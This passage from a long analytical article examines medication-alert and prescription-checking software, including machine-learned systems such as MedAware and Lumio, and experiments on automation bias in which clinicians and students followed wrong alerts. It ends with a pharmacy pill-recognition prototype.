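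Like the preference in Montreal, this one is limited because it does not depend on whether the alert is right. The prediction came from a hypothetical algorithm, and the clinicians had no information about its accuracy. A precise percentage could make an alert more persuasive even if the number was badly wrong. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the alerts led to better prescribing. Mayo Clinic's *Mayo researchers develop AI-enhanced strategy to personalize medication alerts* describes trials in real clinics as the next step.

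The clinicians' comments better show how they might respond. One asked what to compare a 74% chance of recovery with, and the most common request was for the alert to suggest other drugs. A family doctor said they would probably switch drugs after the generic alert, but if the next drug also raised an alert, they might "just click something to get it to go away". Others said they would avoid drugs with genetic alerts, which would be a commission error if those drugs were right for the patient.

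All three alerts concerned a single drug, so the survey doesn't show whether order flags are better than profile flags. It does support one reason for preferring order flags, since clinicians like alerts to be specific to the decision in front of them. They also want alerts to be brief. Hospital pharmacists in *Implementation and Usability of a Medication Decision Support Tool Among Hospital Pharmacists* complained that their software sometimes gave so much information that they had trouble finding the most important alerts.

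### Merging alerts by risk

An alert can cover several drugs and still be specific if it names the danger they share. First Databank (FDB), which supplies drug information to pharmacies and hospitals, sells software that works this way. In a press release about a conference poster, FDB (2026) described testing the approach with data from a large American chain of community pharmacies. The software assigns each alert to one clinical consequence, such as bleeding, and merges alerts with the same consequence into one "Risk of" message that also recommends an action, such as calling the prescriber or counselling the patient.

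Merging can remove many alerts without losing any information. If every pair of a patient's *n* drugs increases the risk of bleeding, ordinary interaction software could raise *n*(*n* − 1)/2 alerts, which is three for three drugs and six for four. The merged version would raise one alert, and unlike a Montreal profile flag, it would show the pharmacist what kind of problem to look for.

FDB reports that pharmacists had received an average of 241.5 alerts per 250 prescriptions, almost one per prescription, and that the number fell to under 50. It calls this a 70% reduction, which would leave about 72 alerts, but a fall to under 50 is a reduction of at least 79%. The release does not explain the difference.

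The company also says that pharmacists accepted more than 75% of the recommended actions. This figure is hard to compare with the override rates of around 90% in hospitals, because accepting a suggestion to hand the patient a leaflet is much easier than changing a prescription. The release gives no acceptance rate from before the change, and no independent group has confirmed the results.

Merging was also only one of several changes. The software stopped repeating alerts that a pharmacist had already overridden, ignored old diagnoses of short-term illnesses, and raised or lowered an alert's priority based on the patient's other risks. These changes can hide a warning altogether. Hiding repeats often makes sense, because Ancker and colleagues found that even clinicians who had accepted an alert the first time overrode most of its repeats. But if a pharmacist overrides a valid alert by mistake,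 the software may not show it again when the patient returns for a refill.

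## Machine-learned warnings in working hospitals

Software that learns from past prescriptions can raise far fewer alerts than fixed rules do, and clinicians seem to act on a larger share of them. On one ward in Israel, doctors changed their orders after 43% of a learning system's alerts, compared with 5.3% of the alerts from the hospital's older rules. But few hospitals have reported such figures, and much of the evidence comes from reviewers judging alerts that no prescriber saw.

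### MedAware on past records in Boston

Several of the main studies concern MedAware, an anomaly detector from the Israeli company of the same name. According to MedCity News, it can flag a wrong drug, a drug ordered for the wrong patient, or a drug that has become riskier because of a new test result or a change in the patient's vital signs.

In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017) ran MedAware on five years of records for 747,985 patients. It raised 15,693 alerts, about two for every 100 patients. The prescriptions were years old, so the researchers sampled 300 alerts and read the patients' charts to decide whether a warning would have been justified. About three-quarters of the sampled alerts were valid, and three-quarters of the valid ones were useful, so 57% of the sampled alerts might have been worth a doctor's time.

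These percentages may be based on fewer than half of the 300 alerts. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) report in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* that 96 of 126 alerts were valid.

Ronen Rozenblum of Harvard Medical School led a second study on the Boston records, *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020). MedAware raised 10,668 alerts. Reviewers again checked 300 and found that 92% were accurate, meaning they matched the structured data in the record, but only 79.7% were clinically valid. An accurate alert can be clinically invalid if, for instance, the doctor explained an unusual drug in a free-text note that the software did not read.

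Rozenblum told MedCity News that the algorithm had improved since the first study. The share of valid alerts rose from 76.2% to 79.7%, but this is weak evidence of improvement because samples of 126 and 300 could easily differ by that much through chance. The hospitals' existing rules would not have raised 68.2% of the alerts, so MedAware was finding mostly different problems. A hospital thinking of replacing its rules would also need to know which valid alerts it would lose.

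Medical Xpress' *Machine learning system makes more alerts for med errors* (2020) reports that Becton Dickinson, a medical device company, funded the 2020 study and that several of its authors disclosed financial ties to the medical technology industry. MedCity News says MedAware had no part in the study's design or funding.

The study estimated that the alerts could have prevented $1.3 million in healthcare costs across the full patient population if prescribers had acted on all the useful ones. If they had acted on only 43%, the saving would have been about $560,000. Rozenblum's team acknowledged that the value of the alerts was "highly contingent on whether and how clinicians respond", which old records could not show.

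### MedAware on a ward at Sheba

In 2019, Segal and colleagues reported on the live use of MedAware at Sheba Medical Center, a large Israeli hospital. MedCity News (2018) reports that MedAware approached Sheba in the company's early days and that the hospital ran a pilot. According to Graafsma and colleagues, the software first ran for several months in "silent mode", producing alerts that doctors could not see. The hospital then switched the alerts on in one internal medicine department.

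The study covered 78,017 medication orders. The table compares MedAware with the rule-based system that Sheba already used. The last two rows are estimates. They assume that the published percentages for both systems apply to those orders, and they use the count of 282 MedAware alerts given in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*.

| | Older rules | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts as a share of orders | 37.1% | 0.4% |
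| Alerts that staff considered clinically relevant | 16% | 85% |
| Alerts followed by a change | 5.3% | 43% |
| Approximate number of alerts | 28,900 | 282 |
| Approximate number of changes | 1,530 | 121 |

MedAware's advertised claim that its alerts caused more than eight times as many changes in prescribing as the older system is true only per alert. The older rules led to more than ten times as many changes in total. (*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* puts MedAware's changes at 135, or 48% of its alerts, which does not alter the comparison much.) Many of the changes prompted by the older rules may have been trivial, and doctors had to deal with nearly 29,000 alerts to make them. Still, a hospital that switched off the rules because of their low success rate could lose many corrections.

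Sheba kept its older rule-based system running alongside MedAware, so the total number of alerts rose by about 1%. Doctors who were still seeing hundreds of rule-based alerts a week responded to the few from MedAware, which suggests that a good alert can get attention even among many others. It may have helped that MedAware's alerts were rare, at around four a week for the whole department.

The two systems also warned about different things. About 60% of MedAware's alerts came after the original order, when a patient's condition had changed, and the older rules didn't monitor for such changes. An alert that a patient's blood pressure has dropped gives a doctor a new reason to stop a drug, while a doctor who sees an interaction warning when prescribing may have already considered the interaction. Some of the difference between 43% and 5.3% may therefore come from what the alerts reported,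 and a rule that monitored blood pressure might have done as well as machine learning.

Doctors would also have made some of the changes without an alert, since they see new test results anyway. The silent months offered a way to estimate how many. If, for example, doctors had changed 20% of the orders that MedAware flagged without alerting them, the visible alerts would account for only 23 of the 43 percentage points. Gidi Stein, the company's chief executive, told MedCity News that physicians had not known about the mistake in the vast majority of cases. If so, few would have corrected it without an alert.

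A 600-bed Israeli hospital with no such warning software later installed MedAware and got similar results. Reviewers there considered 72% of 399 live alerts relevant, and prescribers changed or cancelled the order after 41%. Stein was among the researchers.

### Useful alerts that change nothing

At both Israeli hospitals, the share of alerts that reviewers approved of was far higher than the share that led doctors to change an order. Even if every change at Sheba followed a relevant alert, doctors would still have left the order unchanged after about half of the relevant ones. Some of those doctors may have been wrong, but others may have checked the patient and decided the risk was acceptable, in which case the alert was useful even though the order stayed the same.

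Reviewers also have time to read the chart, and they judge whether the alert raised a reasonable concern. Prescribers have to decide whether to change the treatment, often while doing something else, and a change means finding another drug or explaining the decision to the patient.

Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, measured both judgements for a tool that checks prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The tool combines more than 1,100 rules with a model trained to predict which orders will need a pharmacist's intervention. Pharmacists see the alerts on a dashboard and decide whether to contact the doctor.

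The tool flagged 88 of 466 prescriptions at the Korean hospital that developed it. Pharmacists considered 76 of the alerts (86%) useful but intervened after only 12 (14%). An alert counted as useful if it prompted a closer look and contributed to a decision, including a decision to continue the treatment and record why. At a second hospital, pharmacists considered 82 of 310 alerts useful and intervened after the same number. They had attended the same training session on rating alerts as the pharmacists at the first hospital, but they seem to have called an alert useful only if it led to an intervention. The share of alerts rated useful can therefore depend as much on the reviewers' standard as on the software.

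### Which prescriptions to read first

When pharmacists cannot read every prescription promptly, a hospital can use a model to decide which ones they read first. Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020) tested a French system, Lumio Medication, for this purpose in *A machine learning–based clinical decision support system*. Like the Korean tool, it combines rules with machine learning. Its developers trained it on records of 94,720 hospital stays and tested it on 3,364 orders for 412 patients.

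Lumio had 74% precision and 74% recall, compared with 54% and 69% for a conventional system. For every 100 prescriptions that needed a pharmacist's intervention, a pharmacist using Lumio would open 100 flagged prescriptions and find 74 of the problems. With the conventional system, the pharmacist would open about 128 and find 69. Corny and colleagues tested Lumio on past prescriptions, not in daily use, so they could not observe whether pharmacists would follow its ranking.

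Lumio missed 26% of the prescriptions that needed intervention. None of the missed errors was life-threatening, but life-threatening errors are rare enough that a test on 412 patients might include hardly any.

A model can miss fewer errors if it flags more prescriptions. Graafsma and colleagues describe one that Balestra and colleagues built at an American medical centre, which had 99% recall but 9% precision and 37% specificity. Those rates imply that about 590 of every 10,000 orders needed intervention and that the model would miss six of them. Pharmacists would have to read about 6,500 flagged orders, a third fewer than if they read every order. A hospital that relied on Lumio's flags alone would save more work but miss a quarter of the problems.

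The danger to a patient with a low ranking depends on whether nurses can give the drug before a pharmacist reviews the order. On many American wards, a locked cabinet holds the drug until a pharmacist approves it, so a low rank means a longer wait for treatment. In Helsinki, nurses can give the drug before the review, so with a longer delay an error is more likely to reach the patient before a pharmacist catches it.

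If a hospital's pharmacists stopped reading low-ranked prescriptions, the errors in them would go unmarked in the records used to retrain the model. The new model would learn that such prescriptions were safe and rank them low again.

Pharmacists could prevent this by reading a random sample of the low-ranked prescriptions, but the sample would have to be large. If they read 300 and found no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Pharmacists using Balestra's model could skip roughly 3,500 of every 10,000 orders, and at that rate up to about 35 of the skipped orders would contain a serious error.

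### Advice to surgeons in China

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist-led surgical medicines prescription optimization and prediction service improves patient outcomes*, studied a model in live use at a Chinese hospital. The hospital's software already applied about 90,000 rules to prescriptions and sent doubtful ones to a pharmacist. Those the pharmacist considered potential errors went back to the doctor, who could change or keep them. Pharmacists objected to only about 1% of the prescriptions the software sent them, and doctors rejected most of the objections.

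The researchers trained a model to predict whether a doctor would accept the pharmacist's advice, not whether the prescription was wrong. The model used 12 facts about the case, including the type of surgery, the type of drug and the doctor's seniority. The hospital built the model into its review software and, in the same year, introduced new procedures for handling disagreements between pharmacists and doctors.

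| Period | Objections by pharmacists | Accepted by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before, records used to build the model | 6,983 | 43.9% |
| Before, records used to test it | 3,495 | 40.6% |
| After | 3,307 | 71.3% |

The rise in acceptance is large, and acceptance had not been growing beforehand, so the rise probably reflects a real change. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of the new procedures or anything else that changed in those years, such as the staff or the mix of operations.

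Pharmacists might also have changed which objections they raised. In the researchers' tests, doctors had accepted 74% of the objections the model predicted they would accept. If pharmacists had used the model to drop every objection it predicted doctors would reject, the acceptance rate would have risen to about 74% even if no doctor had changed their mind. Patients would have been worse off, because doctors would have accepted some of the dropped objections.

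This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because pharmacists raised nearly as many objections in the last period as in the one before it, and the number that doctors accepted rose from 1,420 to 2,358. But pharmacists could have replaced contentious objections with ones that doctors would accept more easily. To rule that out, independent reviewers would have to judge samples of objections from both periods without knowing which period each came from.

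The other outcomes make it more likely that the patients or the hospital had changed. The median stay fell from 13 days to 7, and median hospital costs fell by about a third. Better responses to a few thousand objections could hardly have caused those drops alone. The published figures for length of stay also contain a mistake, since they give a median of 7 days for the last period but say the middle half of patients stayed between 9 and 15 days, and the median must fall within that range. Adverse drug reactions fell from 14 to 6, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.095).

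The hospital could have learned more by introducing the model on some wards before others, in random order, and comparing the changes:

effect of the model = change on wards with it − change on wards without it.

If acceptance had risen by 31 percentage points on wards with the model and by 20 on wards with only the new procedures, the model would account for 11 of the 31 points.

Other developers want to use predicted responses to hide alerts. Graafsma and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues of almost 3.5 million alerts at an American medical centre. The best model could have removed 54% of the alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that clinicians had acted on. That would save a lot of clicking, but this approach treats every past override as correct. The physicians in Seoul overrode many relevant alerts, and a model trained on their responses would learn to hide similar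 ones. Google Research's *A Step Towards Protecting Patients from Medication Errors* similarly cautions that models trained on past orders reproduce what physicians did rather than what they should have done.

### When errors are rare

In *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, King, Abraham and colleagues (2021) used 5.8 million orders from the University of Illinois Hospital, far more data than most researchers in this field have had. Staff there could "void" an order when they noticed it was a mistake, and they had voided 28,695 of the orders, or 0.5%. The researchers trained several models to predict which orders staff would void.

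The best model reached 10% precision at about 20% recall. In 100,000 orders, of which about 490 were voided, it would catch roughly 100 of the voided orders, miss 390 and raise 900 false flags. Its precision is 20 times that of flagging orders at random, and it would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the sound orders. Nine out of ten flags would still be false because there are about 200 sound orders for every voided one. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false flags from 900 to 100, which would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

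The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.80, which means it would rank a randomly chosen voided order above a randomly chosen sound one 80% of the time. That probability does not depend on how many sound orders there are, so a model can score well and still give pharmacists mostly false flags.

The true precision is uncertain because voiding is an imperfect sign of error. Earlier checks had found that about 70% of voided orders were real mistakes. But the records included only the errors that staff had caught, so, as in Montreal, some of the flags counted as false may have marked mistakes that nobody noticed.

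The model's flags might also be hard to act on. Staff voided 4% of orders entered by students, and the model used such patterns, along with gaps in the order form. A pharmacist who learns that an order is risky because a student entered it still has to work out what is wrong with it, if anything. King and colleagues suggest using the predictions to monitor errors and choose orders for review, where this difficulty matters less than in a pop-up alert.

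Around 80% of MedAware's alerts were valid, a much better result than that of King's model, but the standard was looser. MedAware's reviewers counted any alert that raised a legitimate concern, while a flag from King's model counted only if somebody had withdrawn the order. In *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*, MedAware flagged only 3,738 of 1.65 million past orders at Sheba, or 0.2%. If 2% of those orders contained an error, it could have found at most 11% of the errors, even if every flag was right. A doctor would therefore have good reason to read its alerts, but would still need to check the orders it didn't flag just as carefully.

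### Few tests with users

Clinicians have never used most published models at work. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, found 22 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. Thirteen analysed past records and five took place in simulated or artificial settings. The other four were prospective and mainly collected data to develop models. The review found that only a few studies assessed how a system fitted into routine work, and that researchers had not systematically measured recall for anomaly detectors.

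Graafsma and colleagues, who looked only at hospital alerts, found that two of ten systems were in practical use: MedAware at Sheba and a system by Lee and colleagues at a Korean university hospital. The Korean system checked selected drugs for children in outpatient clinics and cut alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month. The system had 73% precision and 81% recall, but these figures do not measure how doctors responded to the remaining alerts.

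The evaluation of the Korean anticoagulant tool, a more recent example, shows why such tests are often short. At least two pharmacists had to review every prescription, flagged or not, so the researchers limited each test to between one and five days. The tool missed none of the 120 prescriptions that needed intervention, but it flagged 19% to 32% of all prescriptions at the three hospitals in the main tests. Jeong and colleagues did not measure whether patients had fewer bleeds or clots, or whether pharmacists would keep reading unflagged prescriptions after months of using the tool.

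## Correct and incorrect alerts in a simulated prescribing system

When prescribing software fails to flag a dangerous error, its users may be more likely to miss the error than if they had no software. In an Australian experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed 49% of errors without alerts and 8% with correct alerts. They missed 78% when the software failed to flag the error and gave a false alert instead.

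Hospital studies can rarely measure this, but in an experiment researchers plant the errors themselves and can withhold the software in some cases.

### Doctors who abandoned right answers

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) tested how 26 British general practitioners respond to wrong advice. Each doctor prescribed for 20 fictional patients on a website. For each patient, the doctor typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. The website then showed a recommended prescription, and the doctor could change their own. Each doctor received 14 right recommendations and six wrong ones.

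On balance, the advice helped. The doctors prescribed correctly in 50.4% of the 520 cases before the advice and 58.3% afterwards. They changed 68 wrong answers to right ones and 27 right answers to wrong ones.

Goddard gives the 27 harmful changes as 5.2% of all cases, or 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. Both figures understate how persuasive the bad advice was, because they include cases where the doctor's first answer was already wrong and so could not change from right to wrong. About half of the first answers were right, so around 79 of the 156 cases probably began with a right answer, and the doctors abandoned about 34% of those. By the same reasoning, they received right advice after about 181 wrong answers and corrected 38% of them, so they took bad advice at almost the same rate as good advice.

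The doctors tended to change answers they were less sure of. Their average confidence, on a six-point scale, was 3.76 for answers they later changed and 4.5 for those they kept. Doctors with more years of practice changed fewer answers, and those who trusted the simulator changed more. Four doctors said afterwards that the advice was unreliable, yet all four had changed prescriptions after seeing it, and two of them had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

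The sample was small and probably unusual. A mailing company emailed 3,005 doctors, of whom 23 clicked through to the study, and Goddard recruited the rest through contacts. Goddard had planned to put half the doctors under time pressure but dropped the idea for lack of participants. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the 27 changes may have been second thoughts. Still, the rate of harmful changes was close to the 6% to 11% of cases found by the studies reviewed in *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), although most of those studies had not set out to look for such changes.

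Because every case came with a recommendation, the experiment could not show what doctors do when the software fails to warn them.

### What the students saw

Lyell and colleagues tested both kinds of failure. They asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients in a web-based system built for the experiment. Each scenario had a short patient history and a list of drugs to prescribe, with three in the simple scenarios and eight in the complex ones.

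Every list contained one prescribing error, such as a harmful dose or a drug that interacted with another on the list. The other drugs were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

After a student entered a drug, an alert could appear with a general warning and some details. The student then had to either remove the drug, or override the alert and give a reason. The alert linked to the drug's entry in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference work. Students could also open the entries from the ordering screen at any time, and the entries contained enough information to identify the error or recognise a false alert.

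Each student had three scenarios with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. A correct alert warned about the dangerous drug. In the scenarios with incorrect alerts, the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug but warned about a safe one. In the scenarios without alerts, the students knew the software was not checking anything.

The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them always to double-check with the drug reference and to believe it if it disagreed with an alert.

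### Missed errors and withheld drugs

| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the real error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The first row shows omission errors. The second row shows commission errors in the last column and, in the other two columns, how often students left out a comparable safe drug when they saw no false alert.

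The paper reports differences in percentage points as "% more", which is easy to misread. It describes students with incorrect alerts as missing 28.7% more errors than students without alerts, but they missed 77.8% of errors compared with 49.1%, which is about 59% more in relative terms. They also withheld "56.9% more" safe drugs, a rise from 7.4% to 64.3%, which is nearly nine times as many.

The paper also reports that incorrect alerts increased prescribing errors by 86.6% and correct alerts reduced them by 58.8%. These are relative changes in the total number of errors, including typing mistakes unrelated to the alerts, and not the share of prescriptions that were wrong. The totals appear to cover 356 scenarios with incorrect alerts but only 324 without alerts. If so, incorrect alerts increased errors per scenario by closer to 70%.

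The students overrode about a third of the false alerts and only 8% of the true ones, so they did not obey the alerts blindly. Some of their reasons for overriding true alerts, such as that the patient was already taking the drug at that dose, resemble those of working prescribers. When they overrode a false alert, they commonly wrote that the drug reference listed no such problem.

Whether a system with these effects is worth having depends on how many real errors it flags. If it flags a share *r* of them, and users respond as these students did, then

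share of errors missed = 8.3% × *r* + 77.8% × (1 − *r*).

This miss rate is lower than the 49.1% that students missed without alerts as long as *r* is above about 41%. A system with 26% recall, which the Montreal model had for single orders, would leave users missing about 60% of errors, more than with no system. A system that flagged 95% of errors would leave them missing about 12%. The students therefore had some reason to relax, given what the researchers had told them about the alerts' accuracy, although they also had clear instructions not to.

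The formula leaves out the safe drugs that users would withhold because of false alerts. It also assumes people respond the same way however reliable the software is. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored highly reliable automation less carefully, so a more reliable system might miss fewer errors but make its users less likely to notice the ones it misses.

### Why the rates would differ in a hospital

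Every scenario in which the software missed an error also contained a false alert, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 77.8% was due to the missing alert alone. A student who removed the drug named in the false alert may have thought the problem was solved, especially if they had noticed that each scenario had exactly one error. The researchers could have separated the two effects by adding scenarios in which the software missed the error and raised no alert.

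The alerts were also wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. Students who noticed may have become more careful, in which case the experiment understates how much people would rely on a more accurate system. But nobody told the students which alerts had been wrong, so many may not have noticed.

The students saw only about six alerts each, too few to make them tired of alerts. In the earlier example, a clinician sees 135 alerts, 40 of them correct. If that clinician responded to correct and incorrect alerts at the same rates as the students, they would fix about 37 real problems and withhold about 61 safe drugs. Clinicians who override around 90% of their alerts don't behave this way. In a hospital with many false alerts, commission errors are probably much rarer than in the experiment, and overrides of correct alerts more common. The result for missed errors may apply better to such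 a hospital, because a clinician who is tired of alerts could still be reassured when none appears.

Inexperience probably made the students more dependent on the software. Over half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* argues that medical students and new doctors may be prone to automation bias because they lack experience or confidence in their skills.

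Experience does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Pharmacists know more about drugs than medical students do, and checking prescriptions is their job, so their rates need to be measured separately.

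Finally, a mistake in the simulation harmed nobody, which may have made students less careful and, in particular, more likely to accept false alerts. Withholding a necessary drug from a real patient has consequences, and somebody usually asks why the drug is missing.

### Interruptions and longer drug lists

The medical students relied too much on the alerts even though they had only one task and no time limit. Many researchers had thought that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once, as Skitka's students did in the simulated aircraft. Lyell and colleagues also tested whether interruptions or a longer list of drugs would increase automation bias, and found no significant effect of either.

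In a third of the scenarios, the system interrupted students once while they were viewing drug information. Before continuing, they had to find and remember three facts and use them to calculate a dose. With incorrect alerts, students missed almost exactly the same share of errors whether or not they were interrupted, but the share of safe drugs they withheld was 9.7 percentage points lower when they were interrupted (*p* = 0.08). Without alerts, the share of errors they missed was 8.9 points higher when they were interrupted (*p* = 0.2).

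These results do not rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researchers chose the number of students to detect differences of at least 25 points between incorrect alerts and no alerts, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points. The interruption was also fairly mild, because half-finished orders stayed on the screen and students could easily resume them. A ward doctor, by contrast, might be called away to another patient for half an hour.

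In the scenarios without alerts, 36 of the 120 students never triggered the interruption, so the researchers left them out of the comparison between the interrupted and uninterrupted scenarios. The remaining students had all begun looking at drug information in the interrupted scenario, but some may not have done so in the uninterrupted one. This could have hidden some of the harm from the interruption.

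Complexity made little difference either. With incorrect alerts, students missed 75% of the errors in the eight-drug scenarios and 79% in the three-drug ones. The only significant difference was without alerts, when students withheld the safe drug in 12.5% of complex scenarios and 3.3% of simple ones (*p* = 0.007). Automation bias cannot explain this difference, since the students had no alerts to rely on. Perhaps the longer drug list gave them more possible problems to worry about.

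*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports that students found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding, which counts against the 2017 paper's suggestion that these scenarios were not hard enough. It also summarises a separate analysis of cognitive load, the mental effort that a task takes. Students who missed errors had experienced a lower load than those who caught them, but there was no difference for commission errors.

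This counts against the idea that the students missed errors because they were overwhelmed, and suggests that they were putting less effort into the task. But missing an error could also have made the task easier, because a student who notices that a dose looks wrong has to think harder about it. An experiment that measures load and errors together cannot separate these explanations.

### Who looked up the dangerous drug

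The prescribing system had logged every drug reference the students opened. In their 2019 paper, Lyell and colleagues used this log to find out who had checked. They left out the interrupted scenarios, so the error rates differ slightly from those above.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the error after looking it up | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
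| Missed the error without looking it up | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

All the students had been told to double-check, but 11 of the 120 never opened a reference in any of the six scenarios. When alerts were incorrect, students looked up the dangerous drug in only 37 of 240 cases. They looked up the safe drug named by the false alert much more often, in about half the cases where that alert appeared. The alerts evidently affected which drugs students checked as well as how much they checked.

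The drop in look-ups explains only a small part of the increase in missed errors. If students had looked up the dangerous drug in 15.4% of cases but otherwise performed as they did without alerts, they would have missed about 54% of the errors, up from 47%. They actually missed 77%.

Most of the remaining increase came from cases in which the student did not look up the drug. Without alerts, students caught the error in 54 of 127 such cases, presumably from their own knowledge, but with incorrect alerts they caught it in 35 of 203.

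Some of those 203 cases must have involved students who knew too little about the drug and would normally have looked it up. That would lower the success rate, but it cannot explain why the number of errors caught fell. If the students who never intended to look anything up had performed as before, they would still have caught about 54 errors, even if everyone else in the group had caught none. Some students seem to have failed to use knowledge they already had. This fits the finding about mental effort, and it means that a hospital could not measure automation bias just by counting how often people open a reference.

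### Whether looking it up is enough

Students who looked up the dangerous drug did better, but many still missed the error. If every student with incorrect alerts had looked it up and done as well as those who did, they would have missed 46% of the errors, about the same as with no software. This estimate may be optimistic because students chose whether to look up the drug, and those who did may have been more careful or may already have suspected an error.

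False alerts had a similar effect. Students who did not look up the drug named in a false alert withheld it 82.8% of the time. Those who did look it up still withheld it 45.9% of the time, even though the entry contradicted the alert.

Lyell and colleagues describe this as "looking but not seeing". Other researchers have proposed that people who rely on automation put less effort into processing the information they check, so they read the right page without taking it in. The data on missed errors only weakly support this explanation. Even without alerts, students missed 35% of the errors after opening the right entry, so reading a drug reference and applying it to a patient was already hard. With incorrect alerts the figure was 46%, but this was based on only 37 cases and the increase could be due to chance.

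Students may also have followed false alerts out of ordinary caution. When an alert warned of a danger that the reference entry did not mention, a student with a fair knowledge of medicines may have thought it safer to leave the drug out, even though the researchers had told students to believe the reference in such cases.

When students opened a reference, those who wrongly followed a false alert had spent about 24% of their time on references, compared with 30% for those who did not. The gap was smaller for missed errors, at 25% against 28%. Students also read less per drug when they had more drugs to prescribe. The published times imply that they spent very roughly a minute on references in total, whether they had three drugs to prescribe or eight.

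If a pharmacist verified 300 orders in a shift and spent 20 seconds reading a reference for each, the reading alone would take an hour and 40 minutes. Lyell and colleagues accept that checking every prescription is impractical. They advise clinicians to check when a drug is unfamiliar or when they suspect a problem, even if no alert has appeared. But a missing alert makes people less likely to suspect a problem.

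Researchers have tried to reduce automation bias by training people about it, exposing them to automation failures and prompting them to verify. According to Lyell and colleagues, none of these methods has had much success. They recommend showing the relevant facts within the prescriber's workflow so that checking takes little effort. Similarly, when doctors in Goddard's study were asked what mattered in the design of such software, they most often mentioned an explanation of the advice.

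An explanation could help clinicians recognise a false alert, because they can compare the stated reason with the patient's record. It can't help with errors the software misses, since there is no alert to explain. For those errors, it may be better for clinicians to judge the order before they see any output, as the pharmacists in Montreal did. But the doctors in Goddard's study also answered first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

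## Pharmacists checking pills with an AI that is sometimes wrong

Pharmacists who checked pills with image-recognition software caught 91% to 95% of wrongly filled bottles, compared with 81% when they worked alone. They did so even though the software gave wrong advice on 18 of every 100 bottles. But its false warnings also led them to reject some correctly filled bottles.

These figures come from a University of Michigan research programme that asked pharmacists what they wanted from such software, built a prototype and tested how people used it. Checking a bottle is simpler than checking a prescription, because the pharmacist has a picture of the right pill and the bottle's contents either match it or don't. The researchers therefore knew for certain when the software was wrong, whereas the Montreal team relied on the pharmacists' own opinions.

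### What pharmacists asked for

*Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* reports on three rounds of online focus groups with eight pharmacists, held between September 2021 and July 2022. The pharmacists check each bottle against a mental list that includes the drug's code number, the imprint stamped on the pill, and its colour, shape and size. They wanted the AI to check the same items and show a tick or a cross for each, so that they wouldn't have to guess what it had checked. If the bottle held the wrong drug, they wanted to know which one. They disliked frequent pop-ups and spoken alerts.

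The pharmacists were less sure about showing the software's confidence as a number. Some wanted to see it, while others feared that each pharmacist would interpret a percentage differently. They also struggled to agree on how confident the software should be before a bottle could go out without a human check.

The researchers asked participants to consider three ways of dividing the work. The pharmacist could decide first, with the software interrupting only if its result was different. The software could show its result first and leave the final decision to the pharmacist. Or the software could approve most bottles by itself and refer uncertain cases to the pharmacist. Participants worried that pharmacists would become complacent if the software had already approved a bottle, or if they knew it would check their work afterwards. Even so, participants generally favoured letting the software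 do more of the checking for low-risk drugs, with pharmacists keeping control of high-risk ones.

The prototype had ticks and crosses, a chart of the software's confidence, a picture of the pill it was most likely to confuse with the one in the bottle, and a verdict of match, no match or unsure. The later experiments used only the ticks and crosses and the chart. Pharmacists in those experiments had to accept or reject every bottle, although the focus groups had wanted an "unsure" option.

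### How the software reached its advice

The software was a neural network trained on photographs from a mail-order pharmacy, where a robot counted pills into bottles and photographed them. From a new photograph, it identified the pills' National Drug Code, a number assigned to each drug product sold in the United States. If that code matched the prescription, the software recommended accepting the bottle.

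To measure its uncertainty, the researchers randomly switched off some of the network's connections each time it examined a photograph. The same picture therefore produced slightly different results on each run. They ran it 50 times and chose the drug with the highest average probability:

average probability of a drug = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₅₀) / 50.

The plain display had four boxes, for imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). Four green boxes meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject". The researchers call this display a "black box", but it showed pharmacists which feature failed to match. The uncertainty display added a histogram of the 50 probabilities for the drug the software had chosen. A single green bar meant the runs all gave a similarly high probability, and a spread of colours meant the probabilities varied.

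A histogram like this shows how consistent the network's answers are, not whether they are correct. If the network mistakes one pill for a similar one on all 50 runs, the pharmacist will see a solid green bar beside the wrong answer.

### Right and wrong advice in 2023

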